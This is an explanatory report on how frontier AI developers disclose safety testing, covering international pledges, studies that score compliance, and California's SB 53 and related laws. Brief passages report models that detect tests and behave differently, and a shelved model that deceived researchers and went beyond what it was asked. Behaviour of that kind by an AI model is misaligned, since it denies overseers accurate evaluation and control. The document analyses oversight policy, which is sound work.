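# Transparency duties and safety testing for frontier AI developers, and how outsiders can verify them

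## What does it mean to ask AI developers for transparency and safety testing?

Governments ask the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models for transparency and safety testing. Safety testing means trying to find out whether a model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, or could do such harm itself by acting in ways its developers never intended. Transparency means telling people outside the company how it tests and what it finds. The two go together because companies do much of the testing on models they hope to sell, and outsiders often have little evidence of the results beyond what the company tells them.

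### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write, program, analyse data and operate software, whereas older systems did one fixed job. The threshold rises as the technology improves, and definitions differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Training computation is easier to measure but is a less reliable guide to danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations misses.

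Few organisations can afford to build a frontier AI model. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks computing power, covers only five of the top developers. The recurring names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* traced more than half of the known large-scale models to American developers and a quarter to Chinese ones.

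### Why outsiders know less

A developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model scored on internal tests. Outsiders can usually only type requests into the finished product and read the answers. Some companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test it. But the weights don't include a record of what the developer tried or saw. Independent scientists can't check by repeating the work either, because it costs too much.

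Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Companies have trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model might help a weapon-maker would be useful to one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios for that reason. But a company can also stay silent to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate outside auditing, complain that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail for a reader to judge whether the company softened or left out bad news.

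Since 2023, a group of academics has roughly measured how much companies disclose by scoring developers on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the monitoring of use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (the project's website gives 41). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators, several of which became stricter that year, and most of the indicators have nothing to do with tests for catastrophic risk. Two other findings are harder to attribute to those changes. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies that the group contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for basic information about the model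 itself, such as its size and architecture.

Developers also use new models inside the company, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that staff at the two companies worry about these models. The public cannot test whether that worry is justified, because it has no access to the models.

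### The parts of a safety test

Most large developers now publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they will test for them, and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or do AI research on their own.

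At its core, a framework is a set of promises that the company will add protections or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, called a threshold. Thresholds differ considerably between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in early 2026, OpenAI required safeguards for "High" models, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It would halt further development of "Critical" models, which could open new routes, until stricter safeguards were in place. Meta used the same two labels, but it would not release a "High" model and would stop developing a "Critical" one. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. To interpret a claim that a model is "below the threshold", a reader therefore needs to know which company's threshold is meant, and which level.

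Developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. For cyberattack, testers might give the model practice systems, each with a piece of information hidden behind its defences, and count how many it breaks into. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through good instructions, useful software tools, repeated attempts and perhaps extra training. A model that fails on a single attempt without tools may succeed if it has tools and ten attempts.

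Red teaming is less structured than a fixed test. A group of people or an automated system tries to make the model misbehave, changing tactics as it learns what works. This can find failures that no fixed test would have included, but it is hard to repeat because the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get. Bengio and colleagues warn against assuming a model is safe because a red team finds no problems, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or money.

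Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep a capable model from causing harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse, and protect the weights from theft. To interpret a test result, readers need to know whether safeguards were on. If they were, a low score may mean only that the model refused to try, and anyone who gets past the refusal could still use the underlying ability.

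At release, the developer usually summarizes all this in a system card, a document that describes the model, its tests and its protections. Some companies call it a "model card", but there is no consistent difference between the two. It is the main evidence most outsiders will see.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

At an AI safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They described frontier AI as a possible source of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the companies developing it have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe.

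One sentence of the Declaration contains most of what governments have asked for since. In it, the signatories promised to build policies that would include "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities", along with evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector capability and research. These measures depend on one another. If a company discloses its testing without any agreed metric, readers cannot compare its results with anyone else's. Metrics do not help outsiders if companies keep the scores private. And a government with no technical staff of its own could receive every test result a company has and still be unable to tell a good one from a bad one.

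The signatories left nearly all the practical details open, though. The Declaration refers to "private actors" and elsewhere to "all relevant actors", but it doesn't list them or set a minimum size. The one passage on what to disclose encourages transparency about companies' "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities, so a developer could satisfy it by publishing its plans without ever reporting the results. The Declaration doesn't specify whether companies should disclose to the public, a regulator or other governments, and it names no body to check that what they disclose is true. Disclosure is also voluntary, since the signatories only "encourage" it. These gaps are unsurprising in a text that Washington and Beijing both had to accept, and the signatories said that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law.

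A smaller group, which did not include China, went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement on talks between ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It gave developers the job of devising and running safety tests. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place, before and after release, and planned to share the outcomes with one another where they could do so securely. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to build the public capability that the Declaration had called for. The participants did not settle how deeply an outside tester could examine a model, or how much the public would learn of the findings.

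Six leading AI companies published safety policies the week before the Bletchley summit. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the policies but said they lacked key details. He called for academics, civil society and government to oversee them, and cautioned that the science of evaluation was too immature to rely on heavily. Later voluntary pledges, and then statutes in California, the EU and elsewhere, have filled in some of what the Declaration left out.

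### One claim, three questions

Suppose a developer makes a familiar kind of claim in a system card: "Our model was tested for cyberattack capability and stayed below our threshold." A sceptical reader can ask whether the developer disclosed its testing, whether the testing happened as described, and whether it was adequate.

The sentence discloses only that some test took place and that the developer was content with the result. It leaves out what the test was, what score the model got, and where the threshold lay. If the developer adds that it gave the model 40 hacking exercises, that the model solved 12, and that the developer's framework sets the threshold at 20, the disclosure is much better, mainly because it is now specific enough to be wrong.

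An outsider cannot tell from the system card alone whether the reported score is wrong. The developer may have tested an earlier version of the model and then kept training it. Staff may have run the exercises five times and reported the lowest score, or dropped a few exercises as faulty that the model had solved. It could also be an honest mistake, such as a figure copied from the wrong spreadsheet. To check, an outsider needs evidence that does not rest only on the developer's word, such as records of the test runs or a chance to repeat them on the same model.

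Even if outsiders confirm that the company tested the right model and that it solved 12 of the 40 exercises, the test may still have been a poor one. The exercises might look nothing like a real attack, or the testers might have allowed one attempt at each where a criminal would make hundreds. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so the 12 could be an underestimate without the testers noticing. The company also chose the threshold of 20, which reflects a judgement about how much risk other people should bear. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate such judgements before a developer releases a model.

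The answers can vary independently. A developer can honestly describe a weak test, run an excellent test and publish nothing, or publish a long, polished report that misdescribes the test. People often mistakenly treat a good answer on one point as evidence for the others, especially when they take a long, detailed system card as a sign that the testing was sound.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

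People also tend to confuse three terms for outside scrutiny. An evaluation, as the term is used here, measures a model. If an independent laboratory runs its own hacking exercises on the invented developer's model and the model solves 30 of them, we learn something about the model but little about whether the developer ran its own 40 exercises as described, since the laboratory used different ones.

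Verification checks whether a claim is true. A verifier can confirm that a model solved 12 of 40 exercises, for example, even if they think the exercises were far too easy.

An audit examines the developer as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that gives others reason to believe its statements are accurate or that it meets a given standard. An auditor of the invented developer might ask who chose the threshold, whether that person was free to delay the release, and whether the company's internal models went through the same test. These questions matter because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, a model can do damage even if it is only used inside the company, and testing one model in isolation will not reveal weak security or pressure on a safety team to sign off. The term "audit"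 is not used consistently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for those that also cover the organisation's processes.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to include both verification and evaluation, with access to non-public information. Verification alone is not enough, they argue, because a company can make itself easy to verify by claiming very little. Their example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which may be true. An auditor therefore needs a standard beyond the company's own statements, and someone has to write it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks yet existed.

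## What have developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, developers first promised a government that they would test their models for severe risks and report on the tests. They have repeated and extended the promise several times since. None of the pledges carries a penalty. Outsiders learn about compliance from researchers who score company documents, journalists, and sometimes the companies themselves.

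### From the White House to Seoul

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomous control of systems, and wider risks to society and national security. They also promised to report publicly on what each model can and can't do, which uses suit it, and what the safety evaluations found. The other six commitments were to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward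 outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, research societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The scope was narrower than the list suggests. In July the commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model without being bound by them. In September the White House reworded this to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The new wording covered companies behind the leaders, but it did not apply when a company released a model slightly weaker than its flagship. The document was three pages long and included no test for deciding whether a company had done what it said.

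Ten companies, including smaller ones such as Inflection, Mistral AI and xAI, joined the talks on safety testing at Bletchley that November. The UK government's statement of the outcome made developers responsible for testing, but it contains no promise by any developer to hand a model over to outside testers.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. It also cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. If Politico's report was right, most of the companies were slow to keep the summit's most useful promise. But the summit's published statement doesn't record such a promise, so outsiders have no wording to check the companies' conduct against. They can't tell whether the companies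 were late, were still negotiating, or had understood the deal differently.

In the next round, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government, which secured the deal with South Korea, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach to safety. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and include the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

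A promise not to build a dangerous model is much stronger than a promise to red-team one. However, the company sets the threshold, runs the test, and judges whether its own mitigations are enough. Outsiders can easily check only whether the framework exists, and the record on that is mixed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had signed by February 2025, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted only twelve companies with a published framework that December. At least four signatories therefore still had no published framework about ten months after the deadline.

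### The Paris Call

The most recent of these pledges is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but not the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

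*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. xAI isn't on either list of signatories. The Paris Call covers fewer of the leading American developers than the White House pledge it builds on, which Google and Meta both signed three years earlier.

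The developers who did sign made one plain promise, to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed outside testing could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practices. Elsewhere in the declaration, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but a company that wants to do little will presumably rely on the weaker passage written for developers.

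Other parts go further than earlier pledges. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which matters because some of the most capable models are never released. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, readers could compare results across companies. But they set no date for any of their commitments. Stanciuc notes that there are no shared limits on risk either, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration toothless.

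Governments seem to have hesitated over the word "verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list it alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version lists only the other three. The signatories don't explain who would verify what in either version that includes the word.

### Scoring the White House commitments

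Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept their eight commitments to the White House. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, most of them close to the original wording, and looked for evidence on each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They did not use leaks or press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 items. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

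The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed last, came bottom with 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming that covered all the risk areas in the commitment, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The weakest area was security for model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.)

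A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. For most of the commitments, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence. A company might protect its model weights well and sensibly keep its methods secret. Public reporting is the exception, because the companies promised to publish, so a missing document breaks the promise. Wang and colleagues found that even OpenAI, the top scorer, had not adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

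The scores can also overstate what companies have done. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did so because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone shared information about risks there. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter reading.

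Wang and colleagues' study can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no earlier measurement to compare with. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, much of what looks like compliance may be work the companies would have done anyway.

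### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, instead scored what each company had committed to in the safety framework it published after Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

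Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers nobody had yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

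The 18% score reflects whether commitments appear in a company's framework, not how good they are or what share of the necessary safety work the company does. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's conduct may differ from its documents, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one with a better-written framework. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The study does show that most frameworks would let an outsider predict or check little of what a company does. For example, a company that says it "may consider" a pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses.

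More encouragingly, a company would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve had already written down. The gap between this score and the median is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. So it's hard to argue that vague frameworks simply reflect the limits of current knowledge, at least where they lack a named risk officer or an internal auditor.

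Two broader indices cover some of the same topics. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which average openness fell to about 40 out of 100, measures disclosure itself, so the objection that public documents may not match conduct has less force there. Companies that publish little deserve their low scores, whatever they do in private. But a perfect score would not show that the disclosed tests were good, or even that they took place.

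The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies' overall safety practices. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition with 33 indicators in six domains, covering much more than the frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave no company better than a C+. A single grade is easy for newspapers to report, but it combines what companies disclose with judgements about whether their plans are adequate, so two companies could earn the same grade for quite different failings.

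### Late cards and a cancelled release

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental and called its most intelligent model. It published a model card about three weeks later. The first card was short, and critics complained that it did not mention Google's own safety framework. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

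OpenAI's explanation relies on the pledge's limited scope. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than the best model OpenAI already had, the company did not have to publish a report on it under the September 2023 wording. Google's reason is harder to accept, because people were already using the model, and a label does not change what a model can do. A card published weeks after release can still be accurate, but any warning in it comes too late for early users, and critics can no longer object before the launch. We can't tell from this whether the companies tested the models properly before release. They may have done all the testing and been slow to write it up.

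The best-known case on the other side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch after its researchers raised safety concerns in internal testing, and OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its headline. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Journal, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

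This is evidence that a company can act on a bad test result even when doing so sets the company back. OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away, and Gangwar says the model was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help. If the tests had been only for show, OpenAI could more easily have released the model and described the problem in mild language near the end of the system card.

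Still, the case is limited evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises. OpenAI may have acted because of them, but it also had good commercial reasons not to sell a product that lies to customers and exceeds its instructions. Outsiders learned of the decision from a newspaper. They were told that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," but not where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop staff from using the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as in users' hands, but outsiders cannot check that without seeing how the company used the model.

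### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

One advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The White House got seven companies to sign within eight months of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law. This was possible partly because the commitments left out everything that would have taken time to negotiate, such as definitions, evidence and monitoring. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of any way to track implementation a basic flaw. Still, vague promises in 2023 were probably better than none, since they at least gave researchers a list to score companies against.

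Defenders also argue that voluntary measures are flexible. Nobody knew in 2023 how best to test a frontier model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures let companies try different approaches and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. This argument is strongest if companies then copy what succeeds. SaferAI's figures suggest that they had done little of this by the end of 2025, since the typical framework was still far from the best that peers had written. A year or two may have been too short. But a company has little reason to adopt a rival's stricter rule unless someone requires it to.

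The argument that voluntary commitments set a precedent for regulation has held up better. Companies wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily after the Seoul summit, and Stelling and colleagues note that both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 now call for them. Because lawmakers were adopting an existing practice, companies had a harder time calling it unworkable. But lawmakers also adopted its weaknesses. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and discretionary phrases throughout a framework make a violation easier to deny.

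Critics' most practical complaint is that the pledges are vaguely worded. After three years of experience and published criticism, the signatories of the Paris text still used "appropriate" twice in the sentence on outside evaluation. This weakens the argument that vagueness is a drafting fault rather than a feature of voluntary pledges, but Wang and colleagues offer some support for that argument. They found that a separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, followed some of their recommendations.

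Developers also face no penalty for breaking their promises. A company can sign a commitment, enjoy the good publicity and do nothing more, and Wang and colleagues warn that the public may mistake the signature for action. Companies do have reputations to protect, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings, especially when their standing affects hiring or relations with regulators. But bad publicity only works on failures that people can see. It can shame a company into publishing a missing system card, but it can't do much about a test that staff ran carelessly and then described well.

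A company can also change its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker or less specific in later versions, without a clear justification. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry at once. Companies can fairly say that they wrote the early versions before they understood the risks, and that a framework nobody may revise would soon be useless. But unless a company publishes a log of changes and reasons, which would take very little effort, readers can't tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

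Wang and colleagues propose something similar for the pledges. Six months after signing, each company would publish what it had done about each commitment and what it had changed as a result. For the Paris Call, that would mean a report by May 2027, but the signatories did not ask for one.

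## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Since 1 January 2026, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has allowed California to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety policy. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader law, covers many of the same companies and comes with a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In all four places, developers have, or soon will have, a legal duty to disclose some information about their safety testing, though the public may not get to read all of it.

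### How three states ended up with nearly the same law

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor to SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements for audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down. Legislators then softened SB 53 further. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" their procedures for testing for catastrophic risk. The final text requires them to describe how they "approach" the subject. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states.

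Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, the National Law Review reported. She had already agreed with legislators to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring most of the law into line with California's. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which includes the country's first requirement for outside audits.

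The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that became law mirrored what the industry already did. The overlap probably explains both why the laws passed and why they require so little that a well-behaved developer wasn't already doing.

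The table compares the four regimes. The Illinois column follows Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
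| Published | Safety framework; transparency report at each release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage risk |
| Sent only to the authority | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
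| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### One release under SB 53

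The statute, in the copy archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. Risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form don't count.

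The invented developer from earlier has a model that solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises against a threshold of 20. We assume here that it trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and earns more than $500 million a year, which makes it a "large frontier developer".

The developer must publish a safety framework on its website. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of its own internal use. The developer decides what to commit to on each subject. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. The developer could therefore have set its threshold at 35 exercises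 or used a different test.

Once the framework is public, though, the company has to follow it. If it promises 40 exercises before every release and runs only 30, it has broken the law, even if the model is harmless. It must review the framework every year, and when it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Companies weakened some of the voluntary frameworks without saying why, and the justification requirement partly fixes that problem. But as the statute is worded, a company could weaken its framework, release a model, and publish the explanation a few weeks later.

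A developer's staff will probably use a model before customers do. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it picks. The public can't see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

The developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. An ordinary system card is enough if it contains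 all this. SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to publish the score of 12 or could just report that the model stayed below the threshold.

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could use the model. The timing rule would now make a delay like that illegal for a model above the computing threshold. Calling the release experimental wouldn't obviously help, because the statute's exception covers models given to others mainly for development or evaluation, and a company would struggle to fit a public launch into it. The duty to publish arises only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so OpenAI, which decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, would not have to publish anything about the tests the model failed.

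The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it has followed its framework. If its staff ran the hacking exercises five times and reported only the lowest score, this is the rule they would most likely have broken. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation, so an honest copying error should not count as one.

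### When something goes wrong

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

The definition is narrower than the name suggests. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. On a plain reading, if a model broke into another company's servers and did $10 million of damage but hurt nobody,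 its developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in that way. The developer wouldn't have to report a thief who had copied the weights but not yet used them, although a government would surely want to know at that point.

Incident reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. The law covers so few companies that the summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

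Employees who speak up are the main safeguard when managers would prefer not to report something. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In court, an employee need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and present the reports to their directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

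SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who saw colleagues discard four bad runs is protected, but a product engineer who only heard about it may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new protections don't cover disclosures to journalists.

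The developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody reviews redactions before publication. An outsider who suspects that a developer is hiding an embarrassing score as a "trade secret" can do little except complain to the Attorney General.

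### A company sets its own exam

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined.

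SB 53 sets no standard for testing. California can punish a developer for failing to run a test it promised, but not for promising a poor test, so vague promises carry less legal risk for a company than precise ones.

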